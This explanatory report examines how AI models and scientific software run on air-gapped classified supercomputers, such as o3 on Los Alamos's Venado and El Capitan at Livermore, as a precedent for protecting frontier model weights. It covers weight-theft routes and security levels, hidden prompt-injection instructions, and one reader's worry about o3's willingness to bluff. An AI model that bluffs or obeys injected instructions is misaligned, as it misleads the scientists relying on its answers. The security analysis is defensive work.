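# Machine learning on air-gapped classified supercomputers and in secret cloud regions, as a precedent for frontier AI labs

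## Air gaps, classified networks and the security scale for AI labs

The United States government keeps classified information on computer networks that are isolated from the internet. Scientists at its nuclear weapons laboratories run simulations on supercomputers inside such networks, and Amazon and Microsoft operate closed copies of their cloud services for Secret and Top Secret work. Large AI models now run in both settings.

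Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, face a related problem because anyone with a model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model. The weights are the very large file of numbers that training produces. Some security researchers argue that labs should keep weights much as governments keep secrets, on isolated machines that few people can reach. Classified systems are the closest working precedent. Much about them is secret, and what outsiders know comes from published rules, operators' statements and failures that became public.

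### Classification levels and their networks

US officials classify information by the harm its disclosure could do. Information is Secret if they can reasonably expect its disclosure to cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret if the expected damage is exceptionally grave. A lower level, Confidential, matters little here. To see classified material, a person needs a job-related reason and a clearance at the right level, which the government grants after a background investigation.

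Agencies often restrict intelligence further by dividing information about their sources and methods into compartments. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to any of them. The usual label for this information is Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, or TS/SCI.

Nuclear weapons information has its own legal basis for classification. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified designations*, information can be classified only under a presidential order, except where the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 or the National Security Act of 1947 provides otherwise. The Atomic Energy Act creates the category of Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them. Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, without a decision by any official. It also has a classification level, such as Secret or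 Top Secret.

These categories generally have separate networks because, if everyone who can log in is cleared for the whole network, nobody has to rely on software to keep a user with a Secret clearance away from a Top Secret file. The Defense Department's SIPRNet carries Secret traffic, JWICS carries TS/SCI, and the weapons laboratories keep their own networks for Restricted Data. All of these are national security systems, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) defines as systems that process classified information or support military and intelligence missions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) now governs them, replacing directives of 1990 and 2022. It puts the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-making and code-breaking agency, in charge of technical standards for keeping the levels apart.

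### What an air gap is

A system is air-gapped when it has no connection to outside networks. Officially, two systems separated by an air gap have no physical connection, and data passes between them only manually, under human control, according to a definition reprinted in a glossary by CISA (2020), the federal cybersecurity agency.

Data still crosses the air gap, because a computer that received nothing from outside would soon be running old software on old data. People in this field call the less classified network the low side and the more classified one the high side, and they move data between them in several ways.

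The simplest way to transfer data is on removable media, such as a disc or drive that somebody carries from one machine to the other. Another is a data diode, a hardware link that passes data in one direction only. A common design uses an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can travel back. The sender therefore gets no confirmation over the link that a file arrived intact.

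The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, defines a *cross domain solution* as a controlled interface for manually or automatically accessing or transferring information between security domains. The device inspects data as well as carrying it. It may check that a file matches a permitted format, remove parts of the file, or hold it for a person to approve. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 8540.01* (2015), a designated department-wide risk executive decides on each use, and the device also needs its own authorisation to operate. A device not on the approved baseline list needs a letter of exception.

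Under the strict definition, a system that receives files through an automatic link has no air gap, however secure the link is. Commercial usage is looser. TechTarget's *air gapping* entry includes "logical" air gaps, where encryption and access rules separate systems that share one network. An operator's claim to be "air-gapped" can therefore mean different things, so it helps to ask what physically connects the system to anything else.

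### A file goes in, and a file comes out

Suppose a scientist on a Secret network wants the new version of an open-source machine learning library. Sites differ in detail and often keep their procedures private, but ingress, the movement of data into the isolated system, commonly runs like this:

1. A member of staff on the low side downloads the library, along with every other package it depends on, and compares the files with the publisher's checksums (short codes that change if a file changes).
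2. Staff scan the files for malware, and someone with the authority to do so approves the transfer.
3. They write the files to a blank disc or feed them into a one-way link. A write-once disc has the advantage that the high-side machine cannot add anything to it.
4. A transfer machine on the high side scans the files again and repeats the checksum comparison.
5. An administrator adds the library to a mirror, a local copy of software packages from which users install as they otherwise would from the internet.

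If somebody forgot a dependency, the process starts again. These restarts cause some of the update lag, the delay between a public release and its arrival on the isolated system.

The main risk in moving material onto a classified network is hostile or broken code, which can do damage inside. The transfer itself discloses no secrets, since unclassified material is allowed on a Secret network.

Suppose the library crashes and the scientist wants to send the error log to its developers. The log was created on a Secret machine, so staff must treat it as Secret until a qualified person decides otherwise. It may contain file names that describe a weapon component, or numbers from the simulation. A reviewer has to know the subject well enough to recognise these, and also has to check for things like hidden metadata, deleted text that the file still holds, and facts that are harmless alone but reveal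 a secret in combination. Retyping a few lines is often the safest course.

Under NIST's definition, an air gap depends as much on human review as on physical disconnection. The glossary entry for "logical perimeter" extends a system's perimeter to every user who receives its output without "a reliable human review by an appropriate authority". The place where that review happens is commonly called the air gap.

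Errors in moving data out of an isolated network are also harder to repair than errors in bringing data in. Administrators can delete a bad package or rebuild a machine, but they cannot undo a disclosure once an outsider has read the document. The Defense Security Service's *DSS Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2018), written for private contractors with classified systems, had separate appendices for assured file transfer and for cleaning up classified spills.

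Egress, the movement of data out of a classified network, is even harder when the data is a trained AI model. Models can memorise passages from their training data, and no reviewer can find those secrets by reading billions of weights. A laboratory that fine-tunes a public model on classified documents therefore has little choice in practice but to keep the new weights on the classified network.

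### Who gives permission to run a system

No classified system may start work until a government official signs an authorisation to operate (ATO). The signature means that the official has seen the system's remaining weaknesses and accepts the risk on the government's behalf.

The usual route to approval has been NIST's Risk Management Framework. The system's owner works out how much harm a breach would do, selects security measures to match, puts them in place and documents them. An assessor tests the measures and lists any shortcomings. The authorising official then reads the results and approves the system, approves it with conditions, or refuses it. The owner must keep monitoring the system after approval. Private contractors overseen by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the successor to the Defense Security Service, follow the agency's manual to complete the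 same steps and obtain authorisation, according to its *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)* page. A contractor's security manager assembles the case, but the contractor cannot approve its own system.

Several documents may apply to one project, such as a company's plan to run a language model for intelligence analysts. Writing on the subject often refers to these documents by number.

The room falls under ICD 705, a directive of the Director of National Intelligence on sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) summarises the directive's specifications, which cover perimeter construction, intrusion detection, access control, soundproofing and protection against stray electronic emissions. A government accrediting official approves the facility.

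The computers in the room come under ICD 503, the same director's rules for managing risk in intelligence agencies' information systems. An authorising official signs the approval on behalf of the agency concerned. The security measures come largely from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a long catalogue of controls covering areas such as passwords, audit logs, maintenance and staff screening. Assessors use it as their checklist, but nobody signs an approval under SP 800-53 alone. NSPM-12 makes NIST's standards the minimum for national security systems unless the responsible committee decides otherwise.

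A further scheme applies when the Defense Department uses a commercial cloud. The department sorts cloud services by the sensitivity of the information they may hold, and Impact Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's network, gives the provider a provisional authorisation. The military office that wants to use the cloud then needs an authorisation for whatever it builds there.

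Amazon Web Services (AWS) reports that its Secret cloud meets Impact Level 6 and ICD 503, and that its Top Secret cloud complies with ICD 503 and SP 800-53. The assessments behind such self-reported claims are not generally public, so outsiders can learn which rules a cloud was approved under but seldom which weaknesses the signing official accepted.

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, is changing its part of the process. In September 2025 it announced a successor to the Risk Management Framework (Department of War, 2025). It criticised the old framework for static checklists and for assessments that captured a single moment. The new scheme has five phases, from design to operations, and uses automated monitoring to keep a system's authorisation continuously up to date. The announcement gave no figures for how much time this would save.

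### Why AI labs enter the comparison

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research institute RAND, explains why model weights are unusually attractive to steal. Building a frontier model takes data, expertise and a great deal of computing power, and reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights skips all of that. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough hardware to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief can also run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage limits.

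The research team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to model weights. These range from guessing passwords to bribery, and include digital access to air-gapped networks, so the team did not treat isolation as sufficient protection. It then defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should withstand. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

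| Level | Attacker it should stop | How the lab holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks | Inside the company, with access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Encrypted, and on servers only |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | On dedicated machines, behind software that makes copying difficult |
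| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | In isolated storage, with hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | On a completely isolated network, except for production use |

The hardware limits at SL4 rely on the size of the model weights, which already ran to terabytes for frontier models in 2024. Over a link that physically cannot carry more than 100 kilobytes a second, one terabyte would take nearly four months to leave, which gives defenders time to notice. The limits do little to protect a model's architecture or a training method. As RAND pointed out, an engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it.

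RAND's benchmark for SL5 includes protection equivalent to that given to TS/SCI material, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on who may supply hardware and software, and eight independent layers of security. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve this level and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

The upper levels of the scale borrow most from the classified world and are the least certain. They rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed about them far more than about SL1 and SL2. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access to them fell to the low tens, but others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

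Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. He proposed data centres that the government would own and public-private partnerships would run, on the model of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. He was arguing for a programme costing tens of billions of dollars, which may have influenced his assessment of existing facilities. Thiergart and colleagues have drafted a standard that turns SL5 into detailed requirements for labs.

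Governments built classified systems to keep data in, while a frontier lab wants to keep its weights in and still change them every day. This difference affects every part of the comparison. A document can stay on a classified system unchanged for decades without losing protection, and a late software update does not make it less secret. At a lab, training continually rewrites the weights, researchers adjust and test copies, and engineers revise the code that reads them. Each revision must cross the air gap, so a delay that would hardly matter for a records system could hold up the lab's main work. RAND's SL5 benchmark puts security first in such conflicts, barring staff from connecting an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical production fault.

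Commercial use also makes isolation harder, because customers pay for output. NIST defines a system's perimeter to include everyone who receives its output without human review, so a public chatbot's perimeter includes every customer. An AI lab could not have a person review every answer its model gives, the way a weapons laboratory can review a single error log before releasing it. For this reason, RAND exempted production use from full isolation and called for research into sealed hardware that would answer queries without releasing the weights.

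## Los Alamos: running OpenAI's o3 on a classified supercomputer

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, announced in August 2025 that it was running o3, a commercial model from the frontier lab OpenAI, on a classified supercomputer called Venado. As a reasoning model, o3 works through intermediate steps before it answers. Few other cases are publicly known in which a frontier lab's model weights have been installed on a government's air-gapped computers. However, Los Alamos runs a finished model, and OpenAI does its training and research elsewhere.

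### An open year, then a classified network

Venado opened in April 2024, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with 2,560 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines a general-purpose processor with a GPU, the kind of chip that performs most AI computation. It also has 920 Nvidia units with only general-purpose processors. Venado ranked as the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer when the laboratory published these figures in August 2025.

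For its first year the machine did unclassified science, including work on materials, disease treatment and the electricity grid. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that one team worked with a German research centre towards a single model that could describe any material, even in extreme conditions. Another team trained a large model to predict how and when materials break, and hoped to extend it to the laboratory's work on fracture-resistant materials. Outside partners, especially foreign ones, generally cannot log in to a classified machine.

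Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computation at the laboratory, said in May 2025 that Los Alamos had always planned to move Venado to its secure network, and that the move came quickly because AI was advancing so fast. He did not explain why the machine had started outside that network.

One likely reason is practical. Venado was the first large US system with Nvidia's Arm-based Grace processors. Much existing supercomputer software is compiled for x86 processors from Intel and AMD and will not run directly on an Arm chip. Programmers have to rebuild it along with the libraries it uses, then check for crashes, wrong results and code that has become slower.

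Faults are much easier to find and fix on an open machine. An Nvidia engineer without a clearance can log in and watch a program fail, and a user can download a corrected library the same day. After the machine moves to a classified network, the library has to come in through a package mirror, and someone has to review the error log before it leaves. It therefore makes sense to find as many faults as possible before the move.

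### The agreement with OpenAI

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put o1 or another of its "o-series" reasoning models on Venado. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, would share it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft, which had already placed GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. OpenAI did not specify Microsoft's role. On 30 January, the day OpenAI announced the agreement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado would move to a classified network.

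Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reported that OpenAI announced the deal at a Washington meeting with members of Congress and the Trump administration, and presented it as support for American leadership in AI. Los Alamos was already familiar with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's timeline begins with a joint biosciences project in July 2024 and includes a Los Alamos report that October on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

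For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety consultations with its own cleared researchers. It did not say who would do the review or whether the company could refuse a use the laboratory wanted. The agreement does not appear to be public.

### The report of locked briefcases

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative reportedly brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. The story comes from *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a Vox article that Joshua Keating (2026) wrote after visiting the laboratory in January 2026. The later reposts and quotations, including one in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, all go back to this article.

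Keating's account of the delivery is plausible but unconfirmed. He interviewed several senior staff, including Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high performance computing, but did not name a source for it. Los Alamos did not mention the delivery when it announced that o3 was running, and neither did the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), which oversees the three laboratories for the Department of Energy.

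This is plausible because removable media are a common way to move data into an isolated network, and a few large drives can hold several terabytes. The guards would mainly have protected OpenAI's property, since a commercial model should contain no classified information when it arrives.

Physical delivery also gets around the limits on output speed that RAND proposed, since someone carrying a drive can leave with the weights in minutes. A lab that ships weights this way needs a record of who made each copy, separate custody of the decryption keys, and a rule for destroying or storing the drives afterwards. Vox described only the locks and the guards, not these other controls. Los Alamos would have had reason to care about them because it had lost track of classified media in the past.

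Delivering the weights also creates another copy to protect. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns more broadly that such partnerships give attackers more targets, as sensitive data moves among organisations with uneven security. A weapons laboratory is probably among the better-guarded places for a copy, but OpenAI does not control the building where it is kept.

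### How long o3 took to arrive

OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025. Los Alamos announced on 28 August that the model was running on Venado, an update lag of 134 days. The stages in between are only partly public.

| Stage | Date | Days after public release | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release of o3 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | OpenAI's release date |
| Delivery of the weights | May 2025 | 15 to 45 | Vox, source not named |
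| Installation | Not public | Unknown | None |
| Approval for classified use | Not public | Unknown | None |
| Announcement that o3 was running | 28 August 2025 | 134 | Los Alamos National Laboratory |

The first users' wait of 134 days is an upper limit, because Los Alamos gave the date of its announcement, not the date o3 started running. NNSA's version of the announcement mentioned only "o-series" models, so the identification of the model as o3 comes from the laboratory and Vox.

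The accounts also disagree about when Venado changed networks. On 8 May, Los Alamos described the move as under way, and in August it said the move had happened "earlier this year". Vox reported that the move happened in August and that scientists had first used "the system" for a wide range of research. If "the system" means o3, some scientists used the model on Venado before it was approved for weapons work. Both accounts could be right if staff began moving the machine in the spring and either finished or received authorisation to operate it in August. Neither organisation has confirmed this.

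If Vox's delivery date is correct, transporting the weights took less time than the steps that followed. The announcement came 89 to 119 days after the weights arrived, and in that time staff had to install and test the model, finish moving the computer and obtain approval. The first delivery was probably slower than later ones would be, because everything around the model was also new. A second model that ran on the same software might need only new weights and a shorter review.

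The wait looks longer for the laboratories because the agreement came 210 days before the announcement. The agreement allowed for o1, which OpenAI had already released, so scientists on the classified side could in principle have had an older model sooner. It is unclear whether Los Alamos waited for a better model or did not have the machine ready.

### What scientists use it for

Staff at the three laboratories use o3 from their desktop computers, typing questions much as the public does with ChatGPT, Vox reported. Demand was overwhelming from the start, and Grider told Keating, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

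Livermore is in California and Sandia's main site is in Albuquerque, so Venado must be connected to sites outside Los Alamos. Presumably an encrypted classified network links the three sites, and the air gap lies between that network and the internet.

Los Alamos named plutonium ageing and safeguards against biological threats as areas of work for Venado. The United States held its last nuclear test explosion in 1992, and the plutonium in many of its weapons is decades old. Radioactive decay slowly changes the metal, so scientists must judge whether an old part will still work. They rely on laboratory experiments, computer simulations and data from more than 1,000 past tests.

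A language model can write or correct the code that runs those simulations, help interpret their results and suggest what to measure next, but it cannot replace the simulations themselves. Teresa Robbins, the acting head of NNSA, similarly said her agency uses AI to analyse diagnostic data, improve the design of experiments and run facilities better. Los Alamos and NNSA announced these uses but gave no result that depended on o3.

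Some of the more striking claims in the Vox article do not describe current uses of o3. Grider's remark that staff can give a weapon a defect and then blow it up in a thousand ways was about simulation on Venado. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, was describing possibilities when he mentioned an explosive that would not go off when dropped, or components that would be cheaper to make.

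Vox also wrote that the chatbot now has access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear data, which may be an overstatement. A model on a classified network has access only to the text that users give it and any databases that administrators connect to it, and Los Alamos has not described any such connections. The laboratory keeps some of its nuclear data on magnetic tapes, away from any accessible network.

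### Fine-tuning, prompts and repairs

It is not publicly known whether the laboratories can fine-tune o3 (train it further on their own documents). They would need the weights in a usable form, suitable training software and OpenAI's permission. Having the weight files might not be enough, since a company can encrypt them and tie them to software that only runs the model. OpenAI wrote that it would "deploy" a model on Venado, which suggests the laboratories would only run it but does not rule out fine-tuning.

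Los Alamos wants models trained on its own data. An August 2026 fact sheet lists building frontier-class models on data that includes weapons tests as something that sustained investment would allow (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). Staff could build these models separately from o3, as they did the model of material failure. They can also paste a classified report into an o3 prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning o3 on classified data would change the weights, and the new copy would then have to stay on the classified network.

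Neither party has said who can read the prompts. Classified systems normally keep audit logs, so some administrators and security staff at Los Alamos can probably see at least part of what users type. Los Alamos shares the system with Sandia and Livermore, and a clearance does not automatically entitle a Sandia engineer to know about every Livermore project, so stored conversations need the same restrictions as stored files.

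OpenAI should receive no prompts over the network if Venado is as closed as the laboratory told Vox. OpenAI's cleared researchers might see some prompts if their work required it and laboratory staff chose to share them.

OpenAI can remotely watch for misuse, suspend accounts, change filters and replace models on its public service, but not on Venado. The company has agreed to give a customer much the same freedom from monitoring that someone who stole the model would have. The promised review of use cases depends on what the laboratories tell the reviewers.

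Repairs are slow for the same reason. If the software around o3 crashes, laboratory staff can fix it themselves, bring in a cleared OpenAI employee, or send out an error report once it has passed review. If the model itself misbehaves, they can work around the problem with new instructions, but a lasting fix probably requires bringing in new weights.

A reader replying to van der Weij's post was alarmed by o3's "catastrophic willingness to bluff" and hoped the laboratories used it only where they could check its answers. The reader had no inside knowledge, but the worry applies to any isolated copy of a model. OpenAI can learn about a weakness from its public users and warn Los Alamos, but the weakness stays on Venado until somebody replaces the model.

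### Changes since August 2025

OpenAI has released newer models since then, but neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos appears to have announced a replacement for o3 on Venado. Scientists there may still be using the original version, which was a year old in April 2026.

Hardware may be part of the difficulty. In 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cited a New York Times report that US intelligence agencies did not have enough Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Anthropic's Mythos ran on older chips, which reportedly made it the only quick option for the NSA's classified networks. Venado's GH200 chips belong to the generation before Blackwell. The report was not about Los Alamos, and Venado may well have enough chips for a newer model, but the report shows that an isolated site can fall behind even when a company is willing to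 supply its latest weights.

The laboratory has ordered two more supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. Moving Venado had cut off a number of unclassified research projects, which Vox gave as a major reason for building them. Vox expected both in the summer of 2026, but that July the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) put full deployment in 2027 and 2028, with a first server due at Los Alamos that summer for testing. Once both are running, the laboratory should not have to take a machine away from unclassified research to get one for classified work.

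Other companies' models have also reached classified networks, mostly at the Pentagon. In May 2026 the Defense Department signed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026), though Martin (2026) counted seven in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. None of these agreements puts another model on Venado.

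By then, OpenAI had made its own Pentagon agreement, with more explicit limits than it had published for Los Alamos. *Our agreement with the Department of War* ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

Anthropic's dispute with the government also reached the Energy Department. The company had been working with NNSA since August 2025 on a tool to detect people seeking nuclear weapons knowledge from AI for harmful purposes. Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the department began reviewing all its contracts with the company after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In a dispute like this one, a supplier can cut off a cloud service, but it cannot remotely switch off weights that a customer already holds on an isolated machine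 unless it has built in an expiring licence.

### Lincoln Laboratory's argument for isolated models

In *Securing Intelligence* (February 2026), Viggh and Tsagaratos of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded defence research centre, made a general case for keeping language models on isolated networks. They argued that a cloud provider can see everything its clients ask, and pointed to Samsung, whose source code leaked through ChatGPT. They also warned that secrets could enter training data, that hidden biases could sway reports and decisions, and that attackers could hide instructions in text the model will read (prompt injection). They concluded that an organisation that runs its model on an isolated network keeps control of its data and operations.

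Los Alamos scientists could not lawfully type weapons data into the public ChatGPT, so they could use a model for this work only if it was isolated. Isolation also keeps their questions out of OpenAI's future training data, unless someone deliberately takes them off the isolated system.

Isolation protects less against prompt injection. Staff routinely bring outside papers and software documentation onto classified networks, and a hidden instruction in one of them would work just as well there. The air gap removes much of the danger because an attacker would struggle to get stolen data out. But the instruction could still make the model give a wrong answer, or expose one project's files to another if the laboratory has connected the model to shared storage.

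o3's biases come with its weights. Los Alamos did not train the model, and OpenAI has not published the training data, so staff can test o3's answers for bias but cannot trace the source. Isolating the system may make the problem worse, because corrections take longer to arrive.

Isolated systems and cloud services overlap, though Viggh and Tsagaratos contrasted them. Amazon and Microsoft run closed cloud regions, where a customer gets isolation without owning a supercomputer. Los Alamos had its own machine and a frontier lab willing to hand over model weights. An organisation without the influence to obtain such weights would have to use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

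Running o3 on Venado keeps the laboratories' secrets from OpenAI, but OpenAI takes a risk by putting the model's weights, the company's most valuable files, on a computer it cannot monitor. A weapons laboratory has guards, cleared staff and decades of experience protecting secrets. A frontier lab that offered the same terms to ordinary companies would trust its weights to sites with much weaker protection.

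## Livermore and Sandia: moving scientific software onto classified machines

OpenAI's o3 came to Los Alamos as a finished product from a single supplier. The scientific programs on the weapons laboratories' classified supercomputers take more work to deliver, because each relies on many other software packages that different groups write and update. ARES, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) uses to simulate fusion experiments, needs 46 of them, according to *Expediting Research with Spack* (2023), an article in the laboratory's magazine, S&TR.

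A classified machine cannot download a missing package, so researchers try to identify everything a program needs before moving it. They build and test the program on an unclassified computer, collect the source code or compiled files, get permission for the transfer, and install the program again on the classified machine.

### El Capitan and its unclassified twin

Livermore's computing centre has three network zones. The Collaboration Zone is unclassified and open to outside partners. The Restricted Zone is also unclassified, but it has fewer machines, and users need special approval and an extra login step. The Secure Computing Facility is classified.

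El Capitan, the laboratory's flagship supercomputer, is in the classified zone and can perform up to 2.79 quintillion calculations a second (Livermore Vine, 2025). Livermore planned its main unclassified counterpart, Tuolumne, to have 10% to 15% of El Capitan's performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance*. One Livermore user guide covers both machines and several smaller ones, so a program that works on Tuolumne should need few changes to run on El Capitan.

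A small twin cannot expose every fault. When thousands of nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer) start a program at once, their searches for the same libraries can overload the shared file system. Livermore could look for such problems on El Capitan itself because it first ran the machine on an unclassified network. Most of the dates below come from *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025).

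| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| March to May 2024 | Compute nodes arrive at Livermore |
| June 2024 | Administrators get access, and the first users follow on the Collaboration Zone |
| October 2024 | Livermore formally accepts the machine |
| March 2025 | El Capitan moves to the classified zone |
| September 2025 | Planned start of regular production work |

The project's readiness criteria included running at least three unclassified codes from the weapons programme, one of which was ARES. ARES ran a fluid-mixing simulation on 2,048 of El Capitan's nodes with four times the throughput of 4,096 nodes on Sierra, the previous machine. The acceptance tests also included LBANN, a Livermore code for training neural networks.

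Before El Capitan moved to the classified zone, LLNL (2025) warned users that a main file system would start empty and that they should plan for losing their data. After the move, a few early users would check that the machine still worked, while staff from the three laboratories adapted and validated their codes. The plan allowed about six months between the move and regular production. The schedule seems to have held, since in October Gonsiorowski (2025), in *LC User Meeting*, listed El Capitan under the round of computing time due to begin in September.

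Los Alamos also moved Venado from open science to classified work. But Livermore kept Tuolumne unclassified, so researchers doing unclassified work still have a similar machine, and programmers can still test the next version of a code on it.

### Finding every dependency with Spack

Todd Gamblin, a computer scientist at Livermore, started Spack in 2013 after watching graduate students lose days and weeks to building software by hand. Spack is a package manager, a program that installs other programs along with everything they depend on. It is open source, and its library had more than 8,900 packages by August 2026, according to *Managing HPC Software Complexity with Spack* (Scott, 2026).

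Supercomputer users need a special package manager because they usually compile programs for a particular combination of processor, GPU and network. Scott estimated that this tuning can change performance by a factor of 10 to 100. It also means that two libraries may not work together if they were built with different compilers or options.

A Spack user names a program and can also specify its version, compiler and options. Spack has a build recipe for each package that lists what the package needs. A component called the concretizer then produces a complete list of packages, with versions and settings that work together. Gamblin compared the process to Sudoku because Spack makes an educated guess and, when it finds a conflict, goes back and tries again.

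These lists can be long. LBANN has 71 packages with 188 dependencies among them. In the worked example in Spack's *Mirrors and Binary Caches Tutorial*, Spack lists 76 packages for a single program, including Python, Perl and several compression tools. Anyone who wrote such a list by hand would probably miss something and find out only on the high side.

Since June 2026, Spack has also been able to produce a software bill of materials, a standard inventory of a program's components. A security reviewer could use one to check a large transfer against lists of known vulnerabilities.

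### Source mirrors and binary caches

Spack can collect the packages on its list in two forms. One is a source mirror, a folder of the packages' source code. A single command on the connected machine fetches all the code that a set of programs needs. Staff copy the folder to the isolated machine and set Spack to check it before trying the internet. Spack then compiles everything locally. Compiling can take hours, but the resulting software suits the machine exactly, and reviewers can read the code beforehand.

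A binary cache contains compiled packages, which Spack can install much faster because it only has to copy them into place. The machine that compiled them must be closely compatible with the one that will run them, so this is where an unclassified twin is most useful. But a reviewer who reads the source code cannot be sure that the compiled file came from that code, so the site has to trust the low-side computer that compiled it.

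In *Using Spack on an "air-gapped" system at the labs*, a mailing-list discussion started by Wilke (2019), Spack user Greg Burgreen described a simple routine that he said he used "all the time". He builds his software on a connected system, packs up the source files that Spack has saved, and copies them across with a recent release of Spack. He then unpacks them and adds a short configuration file that points to the folder.

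Another user, George Hartzell, warned that some packages download more files during installation or when first run. Spack does not track those files, so it leaves them out of the mirror. A researcher can find most of them by rehearsing the installation on the low side with the network off.

*Spack Based Production Programming Environments on Cray Shasta*, by Ferrell, Goetsch and Lapid of Los Alamos, provides some of the better evidence on time and staffing. It describes a software collection that the three laboratories developed together. Installing several hundred packages took around 20 minutes, because most were already in the binary cache. The team released changes every two weeks, but users still waited weeks for software they had requested. These are the team's own figures for its supercomputers in general, and the work may take longer on classified machines.

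Maintenance took much more work than installation. When Ferrell and colleagues wrote their paper, three people had spent almost a month upgrading Spack by two versions and had not finished. The configuration file for each environment was about 1,400 lines long, and roughly 85% of those lines fixed versions and options so that Spack would not change them. The team nearly abandoned Spack, but decided instead to give each release of the collection its own copy of Spack and never upgrade that copy. This would also suit an isolated site, which could bring in one complete release and leave it unchanged.

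S&TR reported a more flattering result, that Spack cut the time needed to deploy 1,300 packages on Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit supercomputer from two weeks to 12 hours. However, Livermore was promoting its own product, and Summit was not an air-gapped weapons machine.

### Getting approval and crossing to the classified side

Wilke had started the discussion because his site had what he called a fairly involved approval process. He thought approval for a first Spack mirror "could take a week or a month", while approval for a small later change might take a few hours. He wanted to send only the changes each week so that nobody would have to review the whole mirror again. His figures are one user's estimates for a restricted system in 2019, made before he had tried the transfer.

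At Livermore, by contrast, a researcher who wants to send files to the classified side applies for an account, and a computer coordinator approves it, according to LLNL's manual for its File Interchange Service. The account does not expire. Users also need an approved plan for classified access and a working login code for each network, according to LLNL's *Quick Start Guide*.

After that, the user copies a file into a folder on the unclassified side. The system queues it within five minutes and sends it over a one-way link, and it typically arrives in 10 to 15 minutes. The manual describes no human review of each incoming file. It makes users responsible for guarding against viruses, though Livermore may run other scans.

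Large transfers can go by tape, which generally takes up to four hours because staff carry the tape from one server to the other. Unlike the automatic link, tape preserves an air gap in the strict sense.

Small technical rules can still make a transfer fail. The service cannot accept a folder, and it replaces hyphens and spaces in file names with underscores. A Spack mirror is a folder of files with hyphenated names, so the user has to pack it into a single archive first. The one-way link can carry up to one terabyte and the tape system up to three. A 70-billion-parameter language model takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, well within either limit.

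Sending files the other way is much more restricted. A division leader or department head must approve the user's account, which needs renewing every year. A derivative classifier, who has authority to decide whether material contains classified information, reviews every file. During the review, the file stays in an area hidden from users and protected from outside changes. Approved files go out by tape within another hour or two.

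Only text files can leave this way, though images and films can leave through a special process. A researcher could send out a cleared error message but not a compiled program or model weights. Livermore can make incoming transfers quick partly because it limits outgoing ones so tightly.

### How missing packages add up

An incomplete list can cause days of delay. Suppose a site transfers files once a week and reviewers need three days to approve a request. Requests can come in on any day, so an approved one waits 3.5 days on average for the next transfer, which brings the average total to 6.5 days.

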